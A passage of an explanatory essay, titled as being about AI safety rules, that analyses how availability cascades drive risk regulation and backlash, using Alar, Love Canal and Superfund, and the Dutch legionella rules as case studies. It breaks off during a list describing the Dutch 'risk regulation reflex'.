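# How AI safety rules can withstand both public panic and political backlash

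## How public alarm turns into regulation, and how it fades

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, whether from a chatbot that talks to teenagers or from the most capable systems that companies build. Governments have written most of them since 2020, in a pattern familiar from older rules on chemicals, air travel and banking. A shocking event frightens the public, and legislators act while the evidence is still thin. Some years later, when attention has moved on, opponents try to weaken the law. The level of public alarm is not a reliable measure of the danger, which may persist after people stop worrying.

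*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), gives the fullest account of how fear becomes law. It describes an "availability cascade", a self-reinforcing process in which a belief about a risk becomes more plausible because people voice it more and more.

### The event and the memory of it

The process depends on a mental shortcut called the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone with several friends who have AIDS will tend to overestimate how common the disease is, and someone who knows no patients will tend to underestimate it. People also underestimate deaths from strokes and asthma, because the press seldom covers them, and overestimate deaths from accidents and electrocution. The shortcut can be reasonable, since a busy person with no data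 may have nothing better to go on. But publicity affects what is easy to remember at least as much as frequency does.

A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that moves a problem up the political agenda. One example is the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which killed all 230 people on board. Rumours of terrorism spread at once, although investigators found no evidence of a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after it was created, and within another month President Clinton had signed most of them into law, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein thought the measures might even increase deaths, because more expensive and slower flights lead some travellers to drive, which is far more dangerous. The hijackings of September 2001 made it harder to call aviation terrorism a trivial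 risk, though the 1996 measures did not prevent them.

An event of this kind can produce a law without a cascade, which begins when people start reacting to one another. If millions of people see the wreckage and each concludes separately that flying is unsafe, they are only using the availability heuristic.

### Following the crowd

In an informational cascade, people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, setting aside their own weaker evidence. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with five acquaintances and a waste dump. Ames says he thinks the dump is dangerous. Barr has serious doubts but believes it because he trusts Ames. Cotton would have laughed at the idea, but he comes to agree because two people he knows believe it. Douglas sees three believers and accepts their view without question. Entin then decides that so many friends cannot all be wrong, so all five believe the dump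 is dangerous, although at most one of them had evidence for it.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), sets out the standard mathematical model, which shows how often a crowd of this sort goes wrong even when everyone in it reasons perfectly. Suppose a product is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. People speak in turn, each calling for a rule or opposing one. Each has a private piece of evidence that is right with probability *p*, here 70%, and can see what earlier speakers did but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

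Say the danger is real. Ann, who speaks first, follows her own evidence and is right 70% of the time. Bob can infer Ann's evidence from her choice. If his agrees with hers, he joins her; if it points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses the coin. That leaves three possibilities:

- Both are right, with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 59.5%.
- Both are wrong, with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 19.5%.
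- They disagree, with probability 21%.

If Ann and Bob disagree, the third speaker, Carol, knows that their evidence cancelled out, and the process starts again with her in Ann's position. If they agree, Carol follows them whatever her own evidence indicates. Suppose they both called for a rule and Carol's evidence is reassuring. She should still think the product 57% likely to be dangerous, so she calls for a rule too. Her choice therefore gives the fourth speaker no new information, which leaves him and everyone after him in the same position she was in.

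Since a disagreement only restarts the process, the chance that the crowd ends up wrong is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. In general it is

(1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)].

A single person relying on her own evidence would be wrong 30% of the time, and a crowd of a million does barely better. If people could see each other's evidence as well as each other's choices, the error would shrink towards zero as the crowd grew. The crowd has a 79% chance of locking onto an answer within two speakers and a 96% chance within four. The same four pieces of evidence can produce unanimous alarm or unanimous calm, depending on which two come first.

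The danger in this example was real, so the wrong conclusion was false calm. Had the product been safe, the same calculation would have given a 25% chance of false alarm. The mechanism does not favour fear over calm. Kuran and Sunstein, whose own examples are nearly all scares, acknowledge that whole nations can come to believe their environment is clean simply because everyone else seems to, and that such silence about a serious danger can cost many lives.

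A prominent early voice can make the crowd more likely to be wrong. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first speaker is only slightly better informed than the rest, everyone follows her at once, so the crowd's choice rests on one person's evidence. With the numbers above, the error rises from 25% back to almost 30%. The same happens when the first piece of evidence is public. A focusing event probably works this way, since it reaches everyone before they have thought about the subject. Unless it is very informative, it would then crowd out more evidence than it adds.

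The 25% is an illustration, not an estimate of how often real publics go wrong. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) recounts laboratory tests by the economists Anderson and Holt in which most participants behaved as the model predicts but many did not. Lasting errors also disappear from the model if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong, because someone eventually gets evidence strong enough to act against the crowd, and others learn from that. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades do not form when people can adjust their behaviour finely to their evidence, since each small adjustment reveals something. Legislators cannot make such fine adjustments when they have to vote yes or no on a bill.

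### Silence, campaigns and the press

Most people consider how they will look to others when they weigh evidence. In a reputational cascade, people voice a belief, or keep their doubts quiet, to win approval or avoid blame. Suppose two neighbours say that a local dump is dangerous, and a third, who is not convinced, agrees so as not to seem callous. A fourth neighbour takes all three opinions as evidence and becomes sincerely afraid, not knowing that the third is pretending. Kuran and Sunstein point to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often misjudged the length of a line when everyone around them gave the same wrong answer, but rarely did so when even one other person gave a different answer.

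Officials have particular reasons to go along with public alarm. An official who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern, in case the public later decides it was dangerous and remembers who wasn't worried. As alarm spreads, doubters are the ones who have to justify themselves, and many stay silent rather than explain why they would risk children's health.

Availability entrepreneurs are people or groups, on any side, who understand how alarm spreads and use it to advance an agenda by drawing attention to chosen events. Environmental groups publicise nuclear accidents, and companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise absurdly large damages awards. Such campaigners may be cynical, but many believe what they say because they have heard it from everyone they know. A campaign can also be the only way to get attention for a neglected problem, because no single citizen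 has much reason to take it up alone. Kuran and Sunstein add that the side with less money can win if it starts a cascade at the right moment, and that it will later seem to have been the stronger side all along.

Their account of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples, includes most of these elements. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used preliminary results from rodent tests to estimate that about one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer from it. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The group wanted the message to come from so many outlets at once that the story would acquire "a life of its own", and it did. Shops and school canteens removed apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or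 take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency put the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but its first correction came after demand had collapsed. The manufacturer stopped domestic sales by the end of the year, and growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

Kuran and Sunstein regard this as a costly scare over a minor hazard. They cite a dissenting 1998 newspaper article by David Rall and Philip Landrigan, who held that the case against Alar rested on solid science, and they concede that one in 250,000 is not a trivial risk for a child. They also say that they picked their examples because these fit the theory well. The cases therefore show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does or how often the alarm it spreads is false.

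Competition in the press spreads alarm faster. A newspaper that holds back a frightening story to check it loses readers, perhaps for good, to rivals that print it. Kuran and Sunstein call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each gains more by abandoning it. The coverage also tends to dwell on the danger and pass over the drawbacks of removing it, which affects what people demand. Reports about the risks of driving change little because everyone can see what life without cars would involve, while the drawbacks of banning a pesticide are much harder to picture.

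The pressure finally reaches Congress, where committees usually give in to it. Members have to respond to keep their seats, and some are availability entrepreneurs themselves. Committees take up hazards one at a time, so nobody has the job of asking whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Members also avoid publicly putting a dollar value on a life, since an opponent could use the figure against them.

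Dutch officials use the term "risk regulation reflex" for the tendency of governments to answer an incident with new rules without weighing whether the rules are proportionate. The term dates from a conference in The Hague in May 2010. Van Tol (2012), in *Opening Editorial to the Special Issue on the Risk Regulation Reflex*, used it both for a hasty response to an incident and for a slower drift towards ever stricter prevention, and warned that the results can restrict citizens and firms, weaken people's self-reliance and eventually damage the government's own authority. The reflex does not need a cascade, because a minister who expects an outcry may act before one starts.

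### How alarm fades

Alarm often fades for reasons that have little to do with the danger. Kuran and Sunstein mention the "pollutant of the month", which dominates the news until another replaces it. A cascade also runs out of new people to persuade. And few people notice a rule's costs during the scare, but once it takes effect, the particular firms and households that bear those costs notice them clearly.

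The consensus behind the rule may be weaker than it looks. In the example of Ann, Bob and Carol, a million people can call for a rule on the strength of two early voices, which together justify about 75% confidence that the danger is real. If one reassuring study is then published, even one no more reliable than a single person's evidence, that confidence falls to 57%. The next speaker with private doubts will put the chance of danger at 36% and will say so. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a cascade fragile, and it stays fragile however many people join, because those who join add no evidence. Even the possibility that the facts have changed can reverse it. In one of their examples, a 5% chance that the right answer has switched gives the crowd a more than 9% chance of switching.

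Fear of disapproval can prolong a consensus, but it can also make its collapse more sudden. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that a consensus is much sturdier when people face sanctions for breaking it. Kuran and Sunstein argue that public belief in a danger, and the policy it produced, can outlast the evidence for both; their main example is the Love Canal waste site in New York State. A doubter who speaks up alone faces disapproval and changes nothing, so doubters tend to stay quiet, which hides how many of them there are. If some shock brings a few into the open, others learn that they are not alone, and opinion can reverse far faster than the evidence does. Attitudes to second-hand smoke reversed in this way between the 1970s, when a person who asked a smoker to move risked an angry reply, and the late 1990s, when smokers risked ostracism.

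This is one explanation for backlash, meaning organised political pressure to repeal, delay, narrow or override a rule after it is proposed or adopted. A law that passed almost unanimously at the height of a scare may have had much less real support than it appeared to, and its supporters may learn this only when the first prominent critic goes unpunished. Backlash also has other causes. Companies that bear the cost of a rule have reason to fight it whatever the public thinks, and they run availability campaigns too, often by reminding people of earlier scares that came to nothing. Alarm and calm can also spread at the same time in different groups, since people discount what outsiders tell them, so a backlash can happen without anyone changing their mind.

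The theory is also better at explaining reversals afterwards than at predicting them. Kuran and Sunstein admit that small accidents of timing can decide whether a cascade starts, and that it isn't always possible to identify those accidents, even in hindsight.

### Overreaction and underreaction

A change in public mood can make the response to a risk too strong or too weak for the size of that risk. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance of an accident that would cost $50 billion. The average loss is $500 million a year, so on a plain comparison of costs and benefits, removing the risk entirely is worth up to that amount each year. A measure that only halved the risk would be worth up to $250 million a year.

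Then an accident happens somewhere, and people come to think the yearly chance is 5%. Or several quiet years pass, and they come to think it is 0.1%. The true risk has not changed, but the spending that looks sensible is fifty times higher after the accident than after the quiet years.

| Yearly chance | Spending that looks justified | Chance of two quiet years in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (calm) | $50 million a year | 99.8% |
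| 1% (true) | $500 million a year | 98% |
| 5% (alarm) | $2.5 billion a year | 90% |

An overreaction is a policy that costs more than the actual risk justifies. In this example, spending $2.5 billion a year would exceed that level by $2 billion. An underreaction is a policy, or the lack of one, that leaves a risk in place when reducing it would be worth the cost. If a rule costing $300 million a year removed the danger completely, it would still seem to cost six times what it saves to legislators who believe the 0.1% figure. By repealing it, they would save $300 million a year but expose the country to an average loss of $500 million a year.

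The last column shows why quiet years are poor evidence about risk. At the true risk of 1% a year, two quiet years in a row occur 98% of the time. At a tenth of that risk, they occur 99.8% of the time. Two quiet years therefore hardly help distinguish between these risks, yet political attention to a disaster tends to last about two years.

An accident is much better evidence about risk than a quiet year, and some rise in concern after one is reasonable. Suppose experts think the yearly chance of an accident is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. An accident is five times as likely on the higher figure, so it should raise their confidence in that figure from 50% to 83%. Two quiet years should then lower it to 82%, and it would take about 39 to bring it back to 50%. This assumes that the underlying risk stays constant, which is doubtful for any technology that changes quickly. A year or two without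 a disaster would not be enough to justify relaxing, but other information, such as a test showing that a safeguard works, could justify it long before 39 years had passed.

A stricter rule is also not always safer. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argued that every precaution creates its own hazards, and that people who think they are just being careful usually focus on whichever risk comes to mind most easily.

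### Errors or values

The discussion so far has treated the public's view of a risk as an estimate to compare with a correct one. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005), a review of Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear*, rejected this approach. Sunstein had listed the mechanisms that inflate public fear and recommended giving more authority to experts at a distance from politics. Kahan, a law professor, summed up the disagreement in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). He wrote that in one view people are "rational weighers", who balance the costs and benefits of a risk sensibly, while Sunstein saw them as "irrational weighers", who try to do so and fail.

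The critics instead attributed people's beliefs about danger to cultural cognition, which *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* describes as a disposition to adopt factual beliefs about a danger that express one's judgement of the activity behind it. A person who distrusts big business will more readily believe that a factory is poisoning the river than a person who admires enterprise will. In the same rejoinder, Kahan and Slovic (2006) concluded that a real commitment to democracy rules out dismissing such beliefs as faulty reasoning. Experts who do so may be dismissing people's views about what sort of society they want to live in. Braman, Kahan and their co-authors acknowledged that expert cost-benefit analysis has the advantage of keeping a bitter contest between ways of life out of the law. They did not claim to have a procedure that would be both rational and respectful of those differences.

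Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied to his critics that people sometimes fear things without good reason and sometimes ignore serious dangers, and that cultural cognition is one cause of both. He saw cultural cognition as a product of the mind's limited capacity to handle information, not as a competing explanation. People absorb beliefs from those around them, but whether a river contains poison doesn't depend on who believes it. He argued that officials should respect the public's values, but that it is not undemocratic for them to disregard factual errors. A year earlier, he had already granted part of the critics' case, writing that cultural predispositions help determine which examples come to mind.

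The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, the government need not start with bicycles. People may reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary, whether it falls on children and who profits from it. In the example of the $50 billion accident, a citizen who accepts the 1% chance but counts the harm double, because children would suffer most of it, can support spending $1 billion a year without making any error, while one who supports the same sum because she believes the chance is 2% is mistaken about a fact.

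Sunstein's distinction seems right in principle, but the critics' objection matters when an official tries to apply it. Both citizens send the same letter to their representative. If values influence what people believe as well as what they want, the second citizen may be unable to tell which is motivating her. The problem is worst with new technologies, where the experts disagree about the probability of harm and have values of their own. *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, which looks back on ten years of the dispute from the critics' side, reports that Sunstein's position has become the orthodox one in decision science. That position concerns psychology and doesn't settle who should decide how much safety to require when the facts are uncertain. Anyone who calls a law an overreaction therefore needs to estimate the risk and the cost, not just describe the panic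 that preceded it.

### What it means for a rule to hold up

The age of a law is a poor guide to its merit, because a cascade of public alarm can keep a bad rule in place for decades and a lull in concern can end a good one. Whether a rule has held up depends partly on its legal survival and enforcement. Legal survival is the easiest to observe, and means that courts have not struck the rule down and legislators have not repealed it or let it lapse. Enforcement is a more demanding test, since a rule can stay on the books for years while the agency responsible lacks both the staff and the political backing to apply it.

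The most important test of a rule is whether it reduces the risk, which is also the hardest to establish. With common harms, such as road deaths, researchers can compare the figures before and after a law. With rare disasters they usually cannot, because a few quiet years would be likely even without the law. The last test is whether lawmakers or regulators can tighten, loosen or replace the rule as they learn more, without needing another disaster to get it back on the agenda. This can conflict with legal survival, because making a law very hard to amend protects it against a backlash but also makes its mistakes hard to correct.

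## Love Canal and the Superfund law

Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up abandoned hazardous waste sites. Congress created it in 1980, after two years of alarm about Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Kuran and Sunstein use Love Canal as their longest example of an availability cascade and think the danger was largely imaginary. The law is still in force. Researchers have since tracked the residents' health and measured what cleanups achieve at other sites, so there is now evidence for judging both the alarm and the law.

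### From buried waste to a federal law

Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled a disused canal with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The company covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the local school board for $1. A school and a playground went up on the site, with more than 200 houses around it. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and state officials identified it as a major source of an insecticide in Lake Ontario fish. Local newspapers then carried stories of burnt children, nauseating smells and black sludge. People tend to give such images a lot of weight because of the availability heuristic.

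Tests found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. In early 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the finding but judged the levels harmless. According to Kuran and Sunstein, officials did not try to reassure residents at this stage, probably because they expected residents to distrust them and thought the worry would pass.

Lois Gibbs, a housewife living nearby, read the coverage in June 1978 and began taking a petition door to door. She became president of the homeowners' association and, in Kuran and Sunstein's terms, a leading availability entrepreneur. An informational cascade followed, as people who had missed a meeting heard about it from neighbours and small groups compared the air readings from their homes. The local health department cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it did not explain its figures. One mother of three sick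 children looked at a sheet of numbers, burst into tears and asked whether she was going to die.

In August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency. He told residents to stay out of their basements and sought to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents then asked why they would be safe if they stayed. The declaration gave the alarm official backing, and politicians had strong reasons to go along with it. President Carter declared a federal emergency within days. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to have the state pay to move the 239 families nearest the canal.

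Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon suggested that the danger was overstated. Carey softened his statements, but anyone who doubted the alarm in public faced accusations of helping a cover-up. This kind of pressure drives a reputational cascade. Gibbs kept campaigning, and her group decided to take a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news.

The last push came from a study that the Justice Department commissioned in January 1980, which found chromosome abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA could have it reviewed, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page in May. Residents reacted by holding two EPA officials hostage that month, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) lists the study's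 faults: the subjects were volunteers, there was no control group, and the laboratory did not work blind. A later study with proper controls found no excess of abnormalities.

Carey had meanwhile set up an expert panel, which endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but its findings changed nothing. Since purely informational cascades are fragile, the panel's failure suggests that people also feared disapproval, or that residents no longer trusted experts the state had chosen.

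Congress passed the Superfund law later that year and authorised $1.6 billion over five years. The EPA had started drafting a law on abandoned dumps before the 1978 publicity, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to getting it passed. In polls, 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion.

### How dangerous was Love Canal?

Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk. They cited a 1982 EPA study of 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater, which found no evidence of contamination, and a federal health department finding that the area was as habitable as comparison areas. They added that state follow-up studies had found no abnormal health trends and that the American Medical Association and two other national bodies had agreed. Their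 source for this last point was a single report by the American Council on Science and Health, a review of what it called unfounded health scares.

It seems clear that contamination occurred. From 1978, investigators took more than 800 air samples in 400 houses, and Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008) report in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* that levels of two industrial chemicals were highest in the homes nearest the landfill. Austin and colleagues (2011) report in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* that stored blood samples from most of the residents tested contained three of the landfill's chemicals, and that those who had lived closest had higher levels of two of them.

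Residents had also been complaining of smells since the late 1950s, so they were not relying only on newspapers and neighbours. *Love Canal*, by Gibbs's own organisation, the Center for Health, Environment & Justice, adds that the city ignored consultants' advice to cover the canal with clay and did little more than put fans in a few windows. It reports that the state's 1978 study of the 239 nearest families found more reproductive problems than expected. The source is partisan, but if it is right, Whalen had some evidence of harm when he declared the emergency, and Kuran and Sunstein's account leaves that evidence out.

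Establishing whether the chemicals made people ill is much harder. In 1996 the New York State Department of Health began tracing 6,181 former residents. It had interviewed them or their parents between 1978 and 1982. It compared their deaths and cancers up to 1996 with rates in the rest of the state, excluding New York City. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that former residents fared the same as the comparison population, and the range shows the values reasonably consistent with the data, allowing for chance.

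| Outcome | Ratio to the state rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |

The first two rows are strong evidence against the idea that the neighbourhood was dying of cancer. The bladder cancer figure is much less informative because it is based on only 23 cases, where about 16 would be normal, and its range runs from slightly below the usual rate to more than double it. The excess of heart attacks disappears in a comparison with Niagara County, so it probably has a regional cause. Injury deaths were high in either comparison, especially among women. Gensburg and colleagues could not rule out either the chemicals or psychological stress as a cause. If stress was responsible,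 the alarm and the evacuation may have caused some of the harm.

Birth records provide the clearest sign of damage. Austin and colleagues identified 980 women from the group who gave birth to 1,799 children between 1960 and 1996. Children born at Love Canal before the evacuation were significantly more likely to be premature than children elsewhere in the state. Boys born between 1983 and 1996, after their mothers had left, had more birth defects than expected, though this could be due to chance.

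Most of the follow-up's weaknesses would tend to hide harm. It covered about 95% of residents from the 1970s but only about 60% of those from the 1960s, and it left out cancers diagnosed before 1979. Half the group was still under 50 in 1996. Nobody had measured the chemicals before 1978, so the researchers had to estimate exposure from where and when people lived. But they also tested many outcomes, so a few would look abnormal by chance.

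Both camps interpreted the results in line with their earlier views of Love Canal. Scott (2008), in *Former Residents Gather for 30th Anniversary of Love Canal Emergency Declaration*, quotes Gibbs calling the study a "final whitewash" before the department had finished publishing it. The libertarian magazine Reason, in *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, took the findings as proof that the sceptics had been right. That reading is fair for deaths and for cancer as a whole, but it doesn't account for the premature births, which make it hard to maintain that the site posed no significant risk to anyone.

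### What cleanups achieve elsewhere

Even if Love Canal had been harmless, the law might still be worth having, because it covers more than 1,600 other sites. The EPA places the worst of them on a National Priorities List, which makes them eligible for a long-term cleanup. Listed sites are the most polluted in the country and often in poor areas, so simply comparing them with other places is a misleading way to judge the law's results.

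Greenstone and Gallagher (2005), in *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?*, used the programme's early history to estimate how much local people valued the cleanups. The EPA had narrowed nearly 15,000 candidate sites to 690 but had money for only 400. It scored each site from 0 to 100 for danger and listed the top 400, which happened to put the cutoff at 28.5. A site that scored 28 was probably about as dangerous as one that scored 29, but only the second was listed. They compared the areas around the 400 listed sites with those around the 290 that narrowly missed. If people valued the cleanups, houses near the listed sites should have become more expensive. They found no detectable difference in prices, rents or population by 2000, some 17 years after listing. The average cleanup cost $43 million, and they concluded that the local benefits were well below that.

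Gamper-Rabindran and Timmins (2013), in *Does cleanup of hazardous waste sites raise housing values?*, found the opposite. In a 2011 draft, they objected that listing a site is not the same as cleaning it. Many listed sites were still awaiting cleanup, and a listing can lower prices by confirming that the pollution is serious. They also thought the earlier study had averaged over areas so large that most houses were too far away to benefit. They therefore used much smaller areas and compared homes near sites the EPA had finished cleaning with homes near similar sites it had not. Cleanup raised the median value by 14.7%. Cheaper houses seemed to gain most, because they tend to be closest to the waste, but the difference between cheap and expensive houses could have been due to chance.

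This design measures the right event but lacks the near-random cut-off. If the EPA finished sooner in neighbourhoods that were already improving, the estimate is too high. For houses worth $100,000 each, a 14.7% gain is $14,700 a house, so about 2,900 houses would have to gain that much to match the cost of a $43 million cleanup. Only some sites have that many houses nearby.

House prices have a further weakness as evidence in this debate, since they depend on what buyers believe. If buyers have an exaggerated fear of waste, a cleanup will raise prices without making anyone healthier. A cleanup may also protect children from a real hazard without affecting prices, if buyers don't know about the hazard.

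The most useful study is therefore one of births. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) covered five large states between 1989 and 2003. It compared the health of babies born to mothers living within 2 kilometres of a site before and after cleanup, using mothers 2 to 5 kilometres away to account for other changes in the area. Before cleanup, living close to a site was associated with a 20 to 25% higher risk of birth defects. Greenstone had previously found no effect on house prices, so enthusiasm for the programme is unlikely to explain the result.

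The study did not measure which chemicals reached the mothers or show that Superfund is good value. A reader's comment on Legal Planet's blog post about the research, *Health and Superfund* (2012), quotes the paper's warning that it might be cheaper to make sure nobody lives near the sites.

Cleanups under a different federal waste law offer some support. In *The Effects of Hazardous Chemical Cleanups on Birth Outcomes*, Guignet, Vetter and colleagues studied births in North Carolina from 1990 to 2019 and found that cleanup cut the risk of premature birth by 6 to 8 percentage points for mothers living within 250 metres. The effect is large but very local, and premature birth was also the outcome that stood out among the births at Love Canal.

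### A law that outlived its funding

The Superfund law has survived, but its original funding did not last. For its first 15 years, three taxes, on petroleum, chemicals and large corporations, helped pay for cleanups. The taxes had a sunset clause, meaning they would expire on a set date unless renewed, and Congress let them lapse in 1995. The trust fund peaked at $4.7 billion soon afterwards and then shrank, and general tax revenue came to cover most of the cost. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), annual appropriations had settled at about $1.2 billion.

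Enforcement weakened over the same period. Chemistry World reports that the authorities finished an average of 71 cleanups a year from 1991 to 2000, 34 a year in the following decade, and fewer after that. Lack of money is the obvious explanation, although the remaining sites may also have been harder to clean. By 2005 the government had spent about $35 billion, and work was unfinished at roughly half of the nearly 1,600 sites then listed. *Can stigma explain large property value losses?*, a study of nearly 34,000 home sales near prominent sites, found that when a cleanup comes 10 to 20 years late, most of its value to local property owners is lost.

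Congress restored two of the taxes without another disaster like Love Canal. The 2021 infrastructure law restored the tax on chemicals from July 2022 until the end of 2031, at double the old rates (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A 2022 law restored the petroleum tax from January 2023 with no expiry date. Congress also allowed the EPA to spend the receipts without a new vote each year. These changes count in the law's favour on the test of whether lawmakers can correct it, but they took more than 25 years and came as part of much larger spending bills.

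The new money has not ended the backlog. The EPA (2025) reports new cleanup projects at 22 sites in the 2023 financial year and plans for 25 more in 2024. Tax receipts have fallen short of forecasts, but Susan Bodine, who ran the EPA's waste office under George W. Bush, pointed out in E&E News' *Superfund tax shortfall* that the fund was not spending the money it had. Its uncommitted balance was expected to grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion in a year. If she is right, the pace of cleanup now depends on the agency's ability to start projects as well as on revenue.

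Three years after the petroleum tax returned, Senator John Barrasso and Representative Mike Carey proposed a bill to abolish it, arguing that it raises fuel prices (E&E News, *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax*). The tax was still in force in January 2026, at 18 cents a barrel. KPMG (2026) noted that a separate tax for oil spills had just expired because it had an end date. The Superfund tax has no end date, so its opponents need to win a vote to get rid of it.

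The remaining test is the law's effect on the risk. The evidence from births suggests that a law that began with a disputed alarm can do measurable good. One reason is that the EPA scored hundreds of sites for toxicity, likely exposure and the number of people nearby, and began with the highest scores rather than simply with the sites that frightened people most. The alarm helped get the law through Congress, and the EPA then used this crude scientific ranking to decide where much of the money went.

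Kuran and Sunstein question whether Superfund's benefits justified its cost. They object that smoking killed about 400,000 Americans a year and poor diet and inactivity another 300,000, while governments spent little on preventing either. They think a much smaller sum than Superfund received could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year if spent on diet and exercise. They offer no detailed estimate, and Congress might not have spent the money on health if it had not spent it on waste. But their argument gets stronger as the programme goes on, because the EPA began with the most dangerous sites and cleaning up the rest will probably bring smaller benefits.

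## Legionnaires' disease in the Netherlands and the campaign against reflexive rules

The case against Superfund came mostly from critics outside government, but in the Netherlands officials themselves came to think that the government had overreacted to a disaster. They paid for research into how this happens. The disaster was a 1999 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease among visitors and exhibitors at a flower show in the town of Bovenkarspel. The disease is a pneumonia that people catch by breathing in water droplets containing *Legionella* bacteria.

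### The outbreak and the water rules

One hospital admitted ten people with pneumonia between 7 and 11 March, and by 11 March doctors had diagnosed six cases of Legionnaires' disease, according to *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections*. Newspapers and a special broadcast alerted the country on 12 March (*Legionnaires' Disease at a Dutch Flower Show*). Den Boer, Yzerman and colleagues (2002) traced the infection to whirlpool spas on display in *A Large Outbreak of Legionnaires' Disease at a Flower Show, the Netherlands*. Investigators eventually counted 188 cases. *Physical Safety*, a report by Van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues from the WRR, an independent scientific council that advises the Dutch government, puts the deaths at 28, while other accounts give 21 or 32.

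The rules that followed went far beyond whirlpool spas. From 2000, the owners of almost every shared water system had to assess the risk of legionella and draw up a plan to control it. In 2004 the government limited the heaviest duties to places such as hospitals, hotels, campsites and swimming pools.

The total cost is uncertain. In *Building a different approach to risk*, Van Tol (2010) told an international conference that the "draconic" rules had cost businesses and government billions of euros, but his slides gave a figure of hundreds of millions. He was about to lead a government programme against such rules, so neither number is a neutral estimate.

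In 2003 the RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, estimated that general measures against legionella cost between €100,000 and €1 million per quality-adjusted life year (De Ridder and Reinders, 2014, *Regulering, toezicht en de risico-regel-reflex*). A quality-adjusted life year is one extra year of life in good health. The institute also estimated that being overweight killed about a hundred times as many people as legionella in drinking water systems. Staff at the agencies responsible for the rules had been complaining that legionella was taking people and money away from less visible dangers.

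The rules were expensive, but these figures don't show that they were absurd. Hospitals perform surgery for malignant brain tumours, which the RIVM found costs about as much for the same benefit. The Health Council, another advisory body, also concluded in 2003 that preventing legionella was relatively expensive, but it advised politicians to consider other factors, including how frightening a sudden outbreak is and how hard it is to control. The council estimated that some 800 cases might be going unreported. The more unreported cases there were, the more illness the rules could have prevented.

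There is little sign that infections fell. Samuelsson, Payne Hallström and colleagues (2023) found in *Legionnaires' disease in the EU/EEA* that reported cases across Europe rose from 1.2–1.4 per 100,000 people in 2012–2016 to 1.8–2.2 in 2017–2019. These Europe-wide figures are weak evidence about Dutch buildings, and reported cases also rise when doctors test more patients.

Later Dutch outbreaks are more informative because several came from sources other than the water pipes of hospitals and hotels. A cooling tower in Amsterdam infected 30 people in 2006, two of whom died. *An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease linked to a municipal and industrial wastewater treatment plant* describes an outbreak in 2022. *Outbreak of Legionnaires' Disease Linked to Newly Installed Residential Water Heaters* (Reukers, Euser and colleagues, 2026) found that 21 of 23 patients had installed the same brand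 of heater at home less than six months before falling ill. The pipe rules may still have prevented other outbreaks, which would not appear in the records.

The rules did better when judged by whether lawmakers can correct them. An unfavourable cost estimate, rather than a second disaster, led the government to narrow them within about four years.

### From incident to rule

The campaign against such rules began in May 2010 at the Day of Risk, the conference in The Hague that produced the term "risk regulation reflex". Its 150 guests included four members of parliament and fourteen professors. The interior ministry followed the conference with a Risk and Responsibility programme, which dealt with physical dangers such as fires, floods and unsafe food.

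Trappenburg, Schiffelers and colleagues (2012), in *De risico-regelreflex vanuit politiek perspectief*, a study by Utrecht University for the ministry, set out the supposed mechanism:

1. An incident occurs, or research reveals a risk.
2. The media cover it at length and call for political action.
3. Politicians and officials assume that citizens want action too.
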